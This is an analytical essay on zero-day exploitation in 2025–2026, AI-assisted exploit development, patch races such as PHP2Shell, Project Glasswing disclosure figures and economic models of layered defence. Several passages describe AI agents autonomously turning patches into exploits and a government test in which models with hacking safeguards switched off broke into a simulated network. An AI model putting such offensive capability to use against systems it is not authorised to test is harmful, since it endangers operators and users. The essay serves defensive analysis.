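Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The group had counted 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The 90 flaws were fewer than one in 500 of those catalogued in 2025.

The count covers only what somebody detected and disclosed. It includes 14 flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls. Charrier and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because most of these devices cannot run software that detects intrusions. The count is inflated in one respect, because phones now have so many layers of protection that some attacks chain three or more flaws together, and each flaw counts separately.

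Google attributed first use of 42 of the 90 zero-days. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, it attributed 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, 15 to state-sponsored groups and nine to financially motivated groups. Three of the vendor attributions and three of the state attributions were only "likely". Surveillance vendors sell spyware to governments, and 2025 was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to them than to state espionage groups. The vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances, where an intruder can stay unnoticed for a long time. Groups linked to China used at least ten zero-days.

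Criminals used fewer zero-days, but a single one can hurt many organisations. In 2025 an extortion group exploited at least one unpatched flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large companies use to run their operations. The group had started by 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a patch. In late September Google began tracking emails that the group sent to executives at numerous organisations, claiming to have stolen their data. In terms of the work-averse model, income per machine was high enough to justify an expensive exploit.

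New flaws look more common in VulnCheck's figures. Garrity reports that 28.93% of the flaws added to the list of exploited flaws in 2025, or roughly 256, had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. In the first half of 2026 the share was 23.43%, or roughly 116 flaws. Early exploitation had therefore not grown by June 2026, even though AI was already helping people find many more flaws.

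The figures are higher than Google's partly because VulnCheck covers many small products. Content management systems, mostly WordPress plug-ins, made up a third of its additions in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's share also includes flaws first attacked after the maker released a patch but before the CVE entry appeared, which are not zero-days. More importantly, the list counts each flaw once, however often attackers use it. If attackers use one old flaw against a million machines and one new flaw against ten, the new flaw makes up half of the exploited flaws but almost none of the attacks.

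The strongest evidence that criminals do more than reuse known flaws concerns ransomware, in which attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws tied to ransomware were first discovered through zero-day exploitation. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so somebody had built one privately. But the sample excludes older flaws that ransomware groups kept using, and spies may have used some of the new ones before the criminals did. Google linked only two zero-days that year to operations that ended in ransomware. Ransomware groups clearly use new flaws, but the 56.4% figure is weak evidence of how a typical ransomware attack begins.

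### AI and the price of a new exploit

The work-averse attacker waits because building an exploit takes a lot of work, and AI can reduce that work. On 11 May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group had a program that got past the two-factor login of a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser.

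HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* attributes the flaw to a logic error: the programmers had hard-coded a wrong assumption about what the program could trust. A program with such an error runs normally and may not crash on odd input, so a fuzzer can easily miss the error. A language model can detect the wrong assumption by reading the code.

The group planned to use the exploit against many targets, but mistakes in its implementation probably interfered. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which released a patch. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google said its discovery may have prevented the attack. Under the work-averse model, mass attackers are unlikely to use new flaws when exploits are expensive. This group planned to use one, but a single case cannot show how common that is.

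By autumn 2026, attackers were using AI widely, though mostly on known weaknesses. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had taken agent software that security testers use to probe clients' systems and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. These agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little, but they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

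This is roughly what one would expect from work-averse attackers whose costs have fallen, because it is easier to use a cheap agent to try old weaknesses on many more targets than to find new weaknesses.

But a weakness that is "not novel" may still be missing from the CVE catalogue. The agency's examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected API, an interface through which programs exchange data. Organisations make such mistakes on their own systems, and these normally get no CVE entry. An attacker who finds one knows something the defender does not, without having discovered a zero-day. Teams that measure themselves by closed CVE entries are likely to miss these mistakes, although they could find them by running similar agents against their own networks.

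In tests, models can already do more than the NCSC described. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier tests and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which an ordinary user would face. A way into a network can consist of several configuration mistakes rather than an unknown software flaw, so the results don't show how many zero-days the models found. They still give reason to doubt that attackers will keep to familiar weaknesses for long.

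### Known kinds of flaw

Defenders can sometimes stop attacks that use new flaws. Cohen's 2003 review of *Writing Secure Code* dismissed the principle in one sentence, for lack of a design basis, and the rest of the review shows what Cohen meant. The book has separate chapters on buffer overruns, web input and databases, but Cohen thought these were largely the same problem, in that programs fail to keep data apart from control. Text that a stranger types into a form should only ever be data, but in many attacks it ends up as a command. Cohen wanted, for example, a single mechanism for interpreting input, built into the system and used by every program on it. Such a design would stop many attacks of this kind, even if nobody had reported the particular flaw.

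Cohen's best example is attacks that overload a program. The book advised programmers to time their routines on different inputs and speed up the slow ones. But an attacker will look for the worst input, which such tests will almost certainly miss. A programmer who works out mathematically the longest a routine can take covers every input, including those nobody has tried.

The zero-days of 2025 mostly support Cohen, because many were new examples of old mistakes. Charrier and colleagues attribute about 35% of the year's zero-days to memory errors, and missing input checks were common in security and networking devices. Browser makers have worked for years to make memory errors harder to exploit, and browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think this hardening is working, but add that attackers have also become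 better at hiding.

The objection is stronger for makers than for operators. A hospital cannot redesign its firewall, but it can limit what an intruder reaches after getting through. A design basis also covers only the conditions its designers anticipated. The AI-built exploit of May 2026 relied on a wrong assumption about trust, which separating data from control would not necessarily have exposed.

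The principle describes real attacks best when a well-funded attacker considers a new exploit worth its price and the defender did not write the software. Examples of such defenders are a journalist whose phone a government wants to read and a company that keeps its records in the same business software as thousands of others. The principle poorly describes attacks on a small firm with an outdated WordPress plug-in, since a mass attacker can usually get in through a flaw that already has a patch. If AI keeps lowering the cost of exploits, users of widely installed software will probably be the next to face new flaws regularly, because a single exploit works on so many machines.

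## The race between finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing a program's versions from before and after a patch, instead of searching for one from scratch. If the new version checks the length of a piece of text before copying it and the old one does not, the old version probably mishandles text that is too long. With open-source software, the source code of both versions is public.

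In Anderson's example, a tester needed a billion hours on average to find a particular bug. Once a patch is released, an attacker can find the bug in the time it takes to read the change, but still has to write an exploit. Releasing a patch therefore protects users who install it but puts those who don't in more danger. The maker usually decides when to publish the patch, so attackers do not fully control the timing.

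On 16 November 2026 Google reported that an attacker had automated the whole process. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, its researchers found a framework of AI agents on the attacker's exposed server. The framework monitored popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, wrote an exploit for the repaired flaw and launched it without human involvement. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported that attackers had used it in real attacks. This single case does not show how many attackers have such a tool, but the framework removes much of the labour that made mass attackers slow to replace old exploits.

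### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, many people expected attackers to win this race on a huge scale. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, had two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. In one of them, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment could cause PHP to leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

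Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers found the bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. But the Foundation admitted that it had found one of the flaws in 2024 and then stalled for months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure*. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus. In 2026, the security firm Calif built working exploits with some help from AI.

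The Foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it told the public. When the flaws' CVE numbers leaked, the project brought the public release of the patches forward to 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers had already recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October. Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

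Some operators took their websites offline as a precaution. Banks in Japan did so, and the security company Malwarebytes, in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, told readers that other websites might be in maintenance mode for the same reason. A bank that closes its website loses business even if nobody attacks, while an attacker whose exploit fails can try the next server.

Most attempts to exploit the flaws failed. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, and German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By the morning of 26 October, a research lab in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, with the busiest hour that morning. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks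 remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation by that afternoon, and no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim.

The best evidence that the exploits could work came from decoy servers run by Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, which recorded 35 successful break-ins. Karimi had configured the servers to be easy to exploit. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to act.

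In the five days after the patch became public, most attackers failed to write an exploit that worked reliably on servers with different settings. Writing one was possible, since the security company Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that its chief executive called "production-grade". The October episode suggests that finding a flaw by reading its patch and exploiting it on a large scale can be very different tasks. It is unclear how much the embargo helped, because the large hosts' early patching removed many targets but the flaws were also unusually hard to exploit.

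### How fast do attackers exploit a flaw?

Published figures for time-to-exploit range from minus seven days to 44 days. They measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 days | Patch release to first exploitation | Mandiant, 2025 | Mean |
| 44 days | Public disclosure to a working exploit in the wild | Attributed to Mandiant, 2025 | Not specified |
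| 8 hours | Disclosure to exploitation | 2026 | "Average" |
| 43 days | Time organisations take to fix a flaw that attackers are known to exploit | Verizon, 2026 report | Median |

The negative figure comes from M-Trends 2026, a report by Google's incident response firm Mandiant that draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. A negative mean does not show that defenders can no longer patch before attackers strike, although Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant’s Data Proves It* interprets it that way. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws five days after the patch is released and a fourth 43 days before. The mean is minus seven days, yet an operator who patched within four days would have been safe in three of the four cases.

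A share is easier to interpret than a mean. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, the first evidence of exploitation came after the CVE entry for about 77% of newly exploited flaws, so the median time from entry to evidence in that sample is positive. However, some of those attacks probably began before anyone noticed them.

The 44-day figure deserves little weight. Claw Times attributes it to the same Mandiant report as the figure of minus seven days, and adds that attackers now exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure. That percentage is presumably a share of exploited flaws, since attackers had exploited only about 1% of all flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. The 44-day figure could still be consistent with Mandiant's if it left out zero-days, because an average that counts only attacks after disclosure can't be negative.

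The figure of eight hours, down from 53 days in 2024, appears in ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*, a summary by a news aggregator. The summary's source may be sound, but readers need to know what sample the figure is based on before they plan around it. The direction of the change is less doubtful, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

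According to ThreatCluster, the median time to fix a flaw known to be exploited rose to 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, and the share of organisations that fully patched such flaws fell from 38% to 26%. Even on the slowest of the three estimates of attackers' speed, the typical exploit therefore arrives at about the same time as the typical fix, and on the other two it arrives six or seven weeks earlier. For the small minority of flaws that attackers use, operators installing patches sooner could help more than makers releasing them a few days earlier.

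### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Before anyone can install a fix, somebody has to check that the flaw is real. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. A member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). The number of bug reports is rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, according to Whittaker.

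The maintainers then have to write a change that removes the flaw without breaking programs that depend on the old behaviour. If they hurry, the fix may be incomplete. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws in November, and that one of the patches was needed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete.

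Next, someone has to turn the corrected code into packages that operators can install. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, did this for the October release, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). As with Log4j, companies that build PHP into their products then have to release their own fixes. Five days after PHP's release, Cisco was still investigating several products and Oracle was still adding to its list. Alspach quotes a consultant who expected large organisations to patch immediately, and small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most because they lack the budget.

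An attacker can skip nearly all of this. An exploit that crashes one server in three may still be good enough, but no maintainer could release a patch that did so. This is probably the most important form of the rule that defenders must play fair and attackers need not. It comes from the defender's duty to keep systems working, and changing the law would not remove that duty.

### Project Glasswing

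The largest public record of fixing falling behind finding comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in open-source software. Six outside security firms check some of the results and report confirmed flaws to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals, which on 2 November stood as follows:

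| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The first number counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone checked them. The outside firms had reviewed about one in six and confirmed 94.2% of those. We can't assume the same rate for the rest, because the project prioritizes the findings that look most serious. Some findings also skipped this review. The firms had passed on only 1,862, while Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers. Many confirmed flaws had still not been reported because nobody had the capacity to do it.

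By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share patched has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding. Anthropic publishes the details only when the maintainer's time to fix the flaw has run out, and anyone can then check that they match the hash.

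VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the harshest review of the project, and it relies mainly on the ledger. It counted only 217 entries marked fixed, 15 more than in early September, although nearly 12,000 candidates had been added in the same two months. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. An earlier review, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Another 18 flaws already had patches when Anthropic reported them.

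The ledger almost certainly understates repairs, though. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches for the same date, up from 421 when Garrity looked in September. By this count, maintainers released about 208 patches in the two months for which the ledger shows 15. VulnCheck's total of 442 CVE entries is also twice the number marked fixed, though a CVE entry can exist before a patch does. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing a notice. Part of the difference may also come from the ledger's delay in revealing details. Garrity suspected careless bookkeeping, which is also possible, since the totals in the different lists did not agree.

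In the ledger, "duplicate" means that two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same bug. Findings that repeat an issue someone else had already reported fall under "withdrawn", which has 419 entries. VulnCheck also seems to have misread the more than 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. It is right, though, that the 94.2% rate makes the project look better than it should, because the rate counts a finding as correct even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer is unlikely ever to fix it.

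The fairest measure of maintainers' speed is the share of reported flaws they have patched, which is 629 out of 5,087. Some critics instead divide 217 by 37,966, which makes maintainers look far slower than they are, because nobody had told them about most of the 37,966 candidates. Even by the fairer measure, seven of every eight reported flaws have no patch, and users still have to install a patch after the maintainer releases it.

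### Who should check the findings?

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects. Maintainers who join can receive findings without waiting for an outside firm to review them, but they then have to check each report themselves.

Early results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, show how much work this can create for maintainers. VulnCheck found that curl had published 34 of the scanner's reports. Its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet judged the other nine. They had read about four reports for every flaw they confirmed. At the outside firms' rate, nearly every report would have been valid. Curl is a hard test because people have searched its code for years, and a report that describes no vulnerability may still describe a bug worth fixing. But for a project with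 one tired volunteer, reading four reports to find one minor flaw might not be worth the effort.

Such a service works best if each report includes evidence that maintainers can check quickly, such as a test that makes the program fail and a proposed fix that passes the project's existing tests. Otherwise, finding flaws faster mainly adds to the maintainers' backlog. Attackers may find some of those unfixed flaws themselves, since similar AI models tend to find many of the same ones.

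### A queue of open flaws

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat unpatched flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and a flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it, whichever happens first. If N(t) is the number of open flaws at time t, then

N(t + 1) = N(t) + new flaws − patches − exploits

and N can never fall below zero. In their simplest example, defenders have a fixed capacity to patch, while the number of exploits grows in proportion to the number of open flaws.

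Without AI, five new flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5. In the second case, AI makes everything four times as fast: the arrival of flaws, the attacks and the patching. In the third, it speeds up everything except the patching. Once the queue settles, departures must equal arrivals, which gives these results:

| Case | New flaws | Patches | Exploits | Average number of open flaws |
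|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 175 |

Yun and colleagues report lower exploit rates of 2.06, 8.24 and 13.23, which can't be right for a stable queue. If five flaws arrive and defenders can patch at most 2.5, the queue will grow forever unless attackers exploit at least 2.5. The pattern is the same with either set of numbers.

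When both sides speed up equally, each flaw is still as likely to end in an exploit as in a patch. But four times as many flaws pass through the queue, so there are four times as many exploits. The increase is exactly proportional in this example from Yun and colleagues, though they write that exploits can grow more than proportionally in this case. If only the attackers speed up, exploits rise sevenfold and attackers get to seven of every eight flaws first.

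The bad result for equal acceleration depends on the assumption that AI also quadruples the arrival of flaws. That is reasonable if AI writes far more code with as many flaws per line as before, or while it is uncovering old flaws. It is less reasonable in the long run for a product whose code hardly changes. If arrivals stayed at five while patching capacity rose to ten, defenders would patch flaws almost as fast as they arrived. In another of the paper's simulations, with 100 new flaws per unit of time, attackers exploited 6.79 when patching capacity equalled arrivals and only 0.29 when it was twice as large. A maintainer team that is always fully busy therefore lacks the spare capacity that would greatly reduce exploitation.

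Yun and colleagues then fitted a more general version of the model to 4,410 flaws reported between 2016 and 2024 in 260 open-source projects. Very long repair times were much more common than a simple model would predict, so a few neglected flaws can keep the queue long for years. In a simulation based on these data, a program that learned when to increase or reduce patching effort cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger total budget. In practice, maintainers cannot always move their working hours to the weeks when reports arrive. The model also treats every flaw as equally important, although attackers ignore most of them.

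### Contests between AI attackers and defenders

Contests between AI agents give one reason for optimism. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran agents in 23 contests where each team had to protect its own copy of the same vulnerable system while breaking into its opponent's. The defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents got into the opposing system in 28.3%.

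The defenders' lead disappeared under stricter definitions of success. Their success rate fell to 23.9% when a patch counted only if the service also stayed available, and to 15.2% when they also had to prevent every intrusion. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, which is the basis for the claim of near parity. With so few contests, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either side.

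The drop from 54.3% to 23.9% may be the more useful result, because it measures how much the need to keep a service running hinders defenders. The contests also leave out the delays that matter most elsewhere, since defenders start at the same moment as attackers and install each patch on a single machine as soon as it is ready. Attackers who only match defenders under those conditions could still have a large advantage over a company that takes 43 days to patch. AI models have also improved so much since 2025 that the percentages are out of date.

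### Giving defenders a head start

Another reply to the pessimists is to give defenders powerful AI tools before attackers can get them, a policy often called differential access. Anthropic has tried a version in which users don't get direct access to the model. Its Claude Security service uses the Mythos 5 model to scan a customer's own code and returns its findings with suggested fixes, according to SecurityWeek. A person has to approve each fix.

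The service was open to business customers, which excluded many of the volunteers who maintain the code those businesses use. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. The Next Web (2026) reported that the grants would pay for patching widely used projects, automating scans and repairs, and developing designs that prevent classes of attack. The credits pay for computation, but projects such as PHP are also short of people who can judge a fix.

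Francis deSouza, who runs Google's security products, expects AI tools to eventually become part of software development and make code harder to exploit than ever. But in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) also warns of a dangerous period before then, when attackers use the same AI abilities against existing software.

A head start helps only with flaws that defenders can find, fix and patch everywhere before attackers catch up. If the lead lasts six months, but a flaw takes five months to be reported to the maintainer and the fix takes two more to reach users, early access has not protected those users. The PHP embargo gave large web hosts a head start, but someone outside the group was attempting an exploit four days before the embargo ended. Early access should therefore help online services most, because their makers can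 find a flaw and install the fix themselves before attackers have a patch to compare with the old code.

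## When the weakest component decides the outcome

An operator who patches 999 of 1,000 servers on the day a fix arrives can still lose data through the last one. People often conclude that a system is only as secure as its least protected part, but that depends on how many parts the attacker can try and whether getting through one is enough.

### Trying every component or choosing one

Suppose that a system has n components, that a break-in at any one of them is enough, and that an attack on each has a chance p of succeeding. If an attacker can try them all and the results are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is

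1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 50 independent components has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 64%. The risk is high because there are so many components, even though no single one is weak. Making one of them perfect would only lower the total to 63%.

An attacker who can try only one component, and knows which has the worst protection, succeeds with a probability equal to the highest p. This is the weakest link in the strict sense, and it calls for different spending. Suppose that one of the 50 components has a 20% chance of giving way and the other 49 have 2% each:

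| What the defender does | Attacker tries all 50 | Attacker picks the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 20% |
| Brings the weak component down to 2% | 64% | 2% |
| Makes the other 49 perfect | 20% | 20% |

Money spent on the strong components is wasted if the attacker picks the weakest one, but it provides most of the benefit if the attacker tries them all. The last column roughly describes a spy who expects one clumsy attempt to ruin the operation. The middle column better describes a criminal with cheap AI agents, because another attempt costs almost nothing.

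The 64% figure also assumes that the components fail independently. If all 50 run the same software, an exploit may work on all of them or on none. The chance of a break-in could then be as low as 2%, but a successful attacker would get into all 50.

### Who has reason to do too little

Different people often protect different parts of a system, and each may hope that the others will do the work. Economists treat this as a problem of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, worked out how the result depends on the way separate efforts combine, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems. Varian illustrates three cases with city walls:

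- Total effort: security depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when all the builders strengthen one wall.
- Weakest link: security depends on the least that anyone does, as when attackers climb over the lowest stretch.
- Best shot, or best effort: security depends on the most that anyone does, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, each party weighs its own benefit against its own cost. When security depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. When it depends on the weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than that party does.

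For example, three companies share a system that is worth 10 to each of them if it stays secure. Effort x keeps it secure with probability 1 − exp(−x), and a unit of effort costs the companies 1, 2 and 5 respectively.

| Case | Chance it holds if each company suits itself | Chance that would be best for the three together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 90% | 97% |
| Weakest link | 50% at most | 73% |
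| Best shot | 90% or 80% | 97% |

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the best-placed company doing everything. That gives the 90% outcome, but 80% is also stable. If the second company has already done enough for 80%, the first cannot build on that work, so it would have to start from scratch and do more, spending 2.3 to gain 1. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that people underprovide more under best shot than under total effort.

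Hirshleifer also found that weakest link moderates the problem. This holds when the parties are alike. If all three companies had a cost of 1, they could reach 90% under weakest link, and no other level would be better for the group. The example in the table reaches only 50% because security is expensive for one of the companies.

Searching a shared library for flaws is close to a total-effort or best-shot problem, since one thorough search helps every user. Companies can leave the search to others, which may be one reason PHP has so few paid specialists. Patching is closer to a weakest-link problem, at least among machines that can reach one another. Varian shows that adding more parties with varied costs makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a newcomer may be better placed than anyone so far, and makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may be worse placed.

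The legal remedies also differ. Under total effort, Varian would hold the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost liable for the others' losses. Under weakest link, everyone has to contribute, so a court needs a standard of due care and should make those who fall below it pay.

For separate targets, *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker goes after the least protected party, so each party can try to be better protected than another. Most internet users have some weak point and still come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains that this is because mass attacks have to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of a user's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than they are worth. This protection depends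 on such research being expensive, so AI agents weaken it by making the research cheaper.

### Waiting to see what breaks

A defender who doesn't know which link is weakest could protect every link or wait for an attacker to reveal the weakest one. Böhme and Moore (2010) call their model of this choice the iterated weakest link. The defender in the model owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 threats. The defender expects the easiest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on, but may be wrong about the order. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack the defender hasn't blocked, if it is profitable. Each attack costs the defender $25,000.

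A defender who knows the costs exactly blocks the 11 cheapest attacks, and the attacker gives up. The results change as the defender becomes less certain:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if all spending comes first | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
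| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty of 1, a defender who can add defences later suffers more than twice as many attacks. The return on security spending still rises from 31.2% to 52.8%, because less money goes to links that nobody attacks. At higher uncertainty, a defender who had to choose all defences at the start would not know what to protect and would protect nothing.

When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. Losses from those purchases rose much more than the banks had forecast, and many banks then began issuing card readers for online payments.

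Waiting makes sense only if the defender can survive the first attack. In the model, an attack costs a fortieth of the asset's value. If each attack destroyed the whole asset, attacks in 15.7% of rounds would cost an average of $157,000 a round, three times what the asset earns. The defender must also notice the attack, work out which link failed and fix it before the attacker has used several others. The defender learns nothing from a spy who copies files undetected, and automated attackers leave less time between rounds. Large upfront costs also weaken the case for waiting, because at moderate uncertainty they lead the defender to buy more protection at the start.

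Böhme and Moore leave out harm to anyone but the defender. This omission matters most for software makers, because their customers suffer the first round of attacks. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends their model to security work before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and makes attacks more expensive. Going by the table, reducing uncertainty from 4 to 1 would cut attacks from 15.7% of rounds to 6.1%.

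### Getting through several layers

Attackers often need more than one break-in to reach their goal. In *The worst truism in information security*, the security engineer Alex Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. Every large system has flaws, so the saying implies that no large system is secure and defence is hopeless. Gaynor proposes that defenders are winning as long as getting in unnoticed costs an attacker more than the system's contents are worth. If a program runs inside a sandbox, for example, an attacker who exploits it may need a second flaw to get out. With monitoring, attackers also have to avoid mistakes, because a single one can alert the defender.

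This is right about most criminals, but an attack can do far more damage than it earns the attacker. The WannaCry attack of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses and brought in about $250,000 in ransom, according to Murphy and Stone. Its purpose is still unclear, so making it unprofitable might not have prevented it.

Defence in depth means using several layers so that an attacker must get through all of them. If the layers fail independently, the chance of a breach is the product of their chances of failing, a rule that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI systems. Three layers that each fail in 20% of attacks will all fail in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks. Each added layer therefore reduces the risk, whereas each added component increases it in the weakest-link formula.

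Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of something that defeats all three layers at once, such as a stolen administrator password. The chance of a breach becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 10.7%

or about 11%. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower this only to 10.1%, while halving the shared risk would lower it to 5.8%. So a defender with a few decent layers should usually look for what they have in common before buying another.

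AI models can be such a shared cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how, when the same kind of model writes, defends and tests software, a flaw in the model's blind spot gets through all three stages. Switching to another model may not be enough, since the models in AISLE's test shared blind spots. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same problem for methods of making AI itself safe. In its example, the chance that several methods all fail is one in ten billion, but only if their failures are independent.

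Layers also have to withstand repeated attempts. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through n layers as

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where p is now the chance that a layer fails. With three 20% layers, 100 attempts give the attacker a 55% chance of success. With six layers, the chance is 0.6%. Each extra layer offsets a fivefold increase in attempts. Most automated attacks today repeat one technique, so a defence that stops the first attempt stops the rest. AI agents could make every attempt different, which is the case the formula describes.

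Attackers may also learn, so that once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for that attacker. In Lohn's example there are 15 layers and 100,000 attackers, each attempt on a layer has a 5% chance of working, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. Lohn puts the chance of any breach below 5%. That is far too low, because the calculation assumes every attacker makes the average number of failed attempts, when some make fewer. At each layer an attacker is about as likely to get through as to alert the defender first, so roughly one attacker in 22,000 passes all 15 layers unnoticed. About four of the 100,000 attackers would succeed, so a breach is almost certain.

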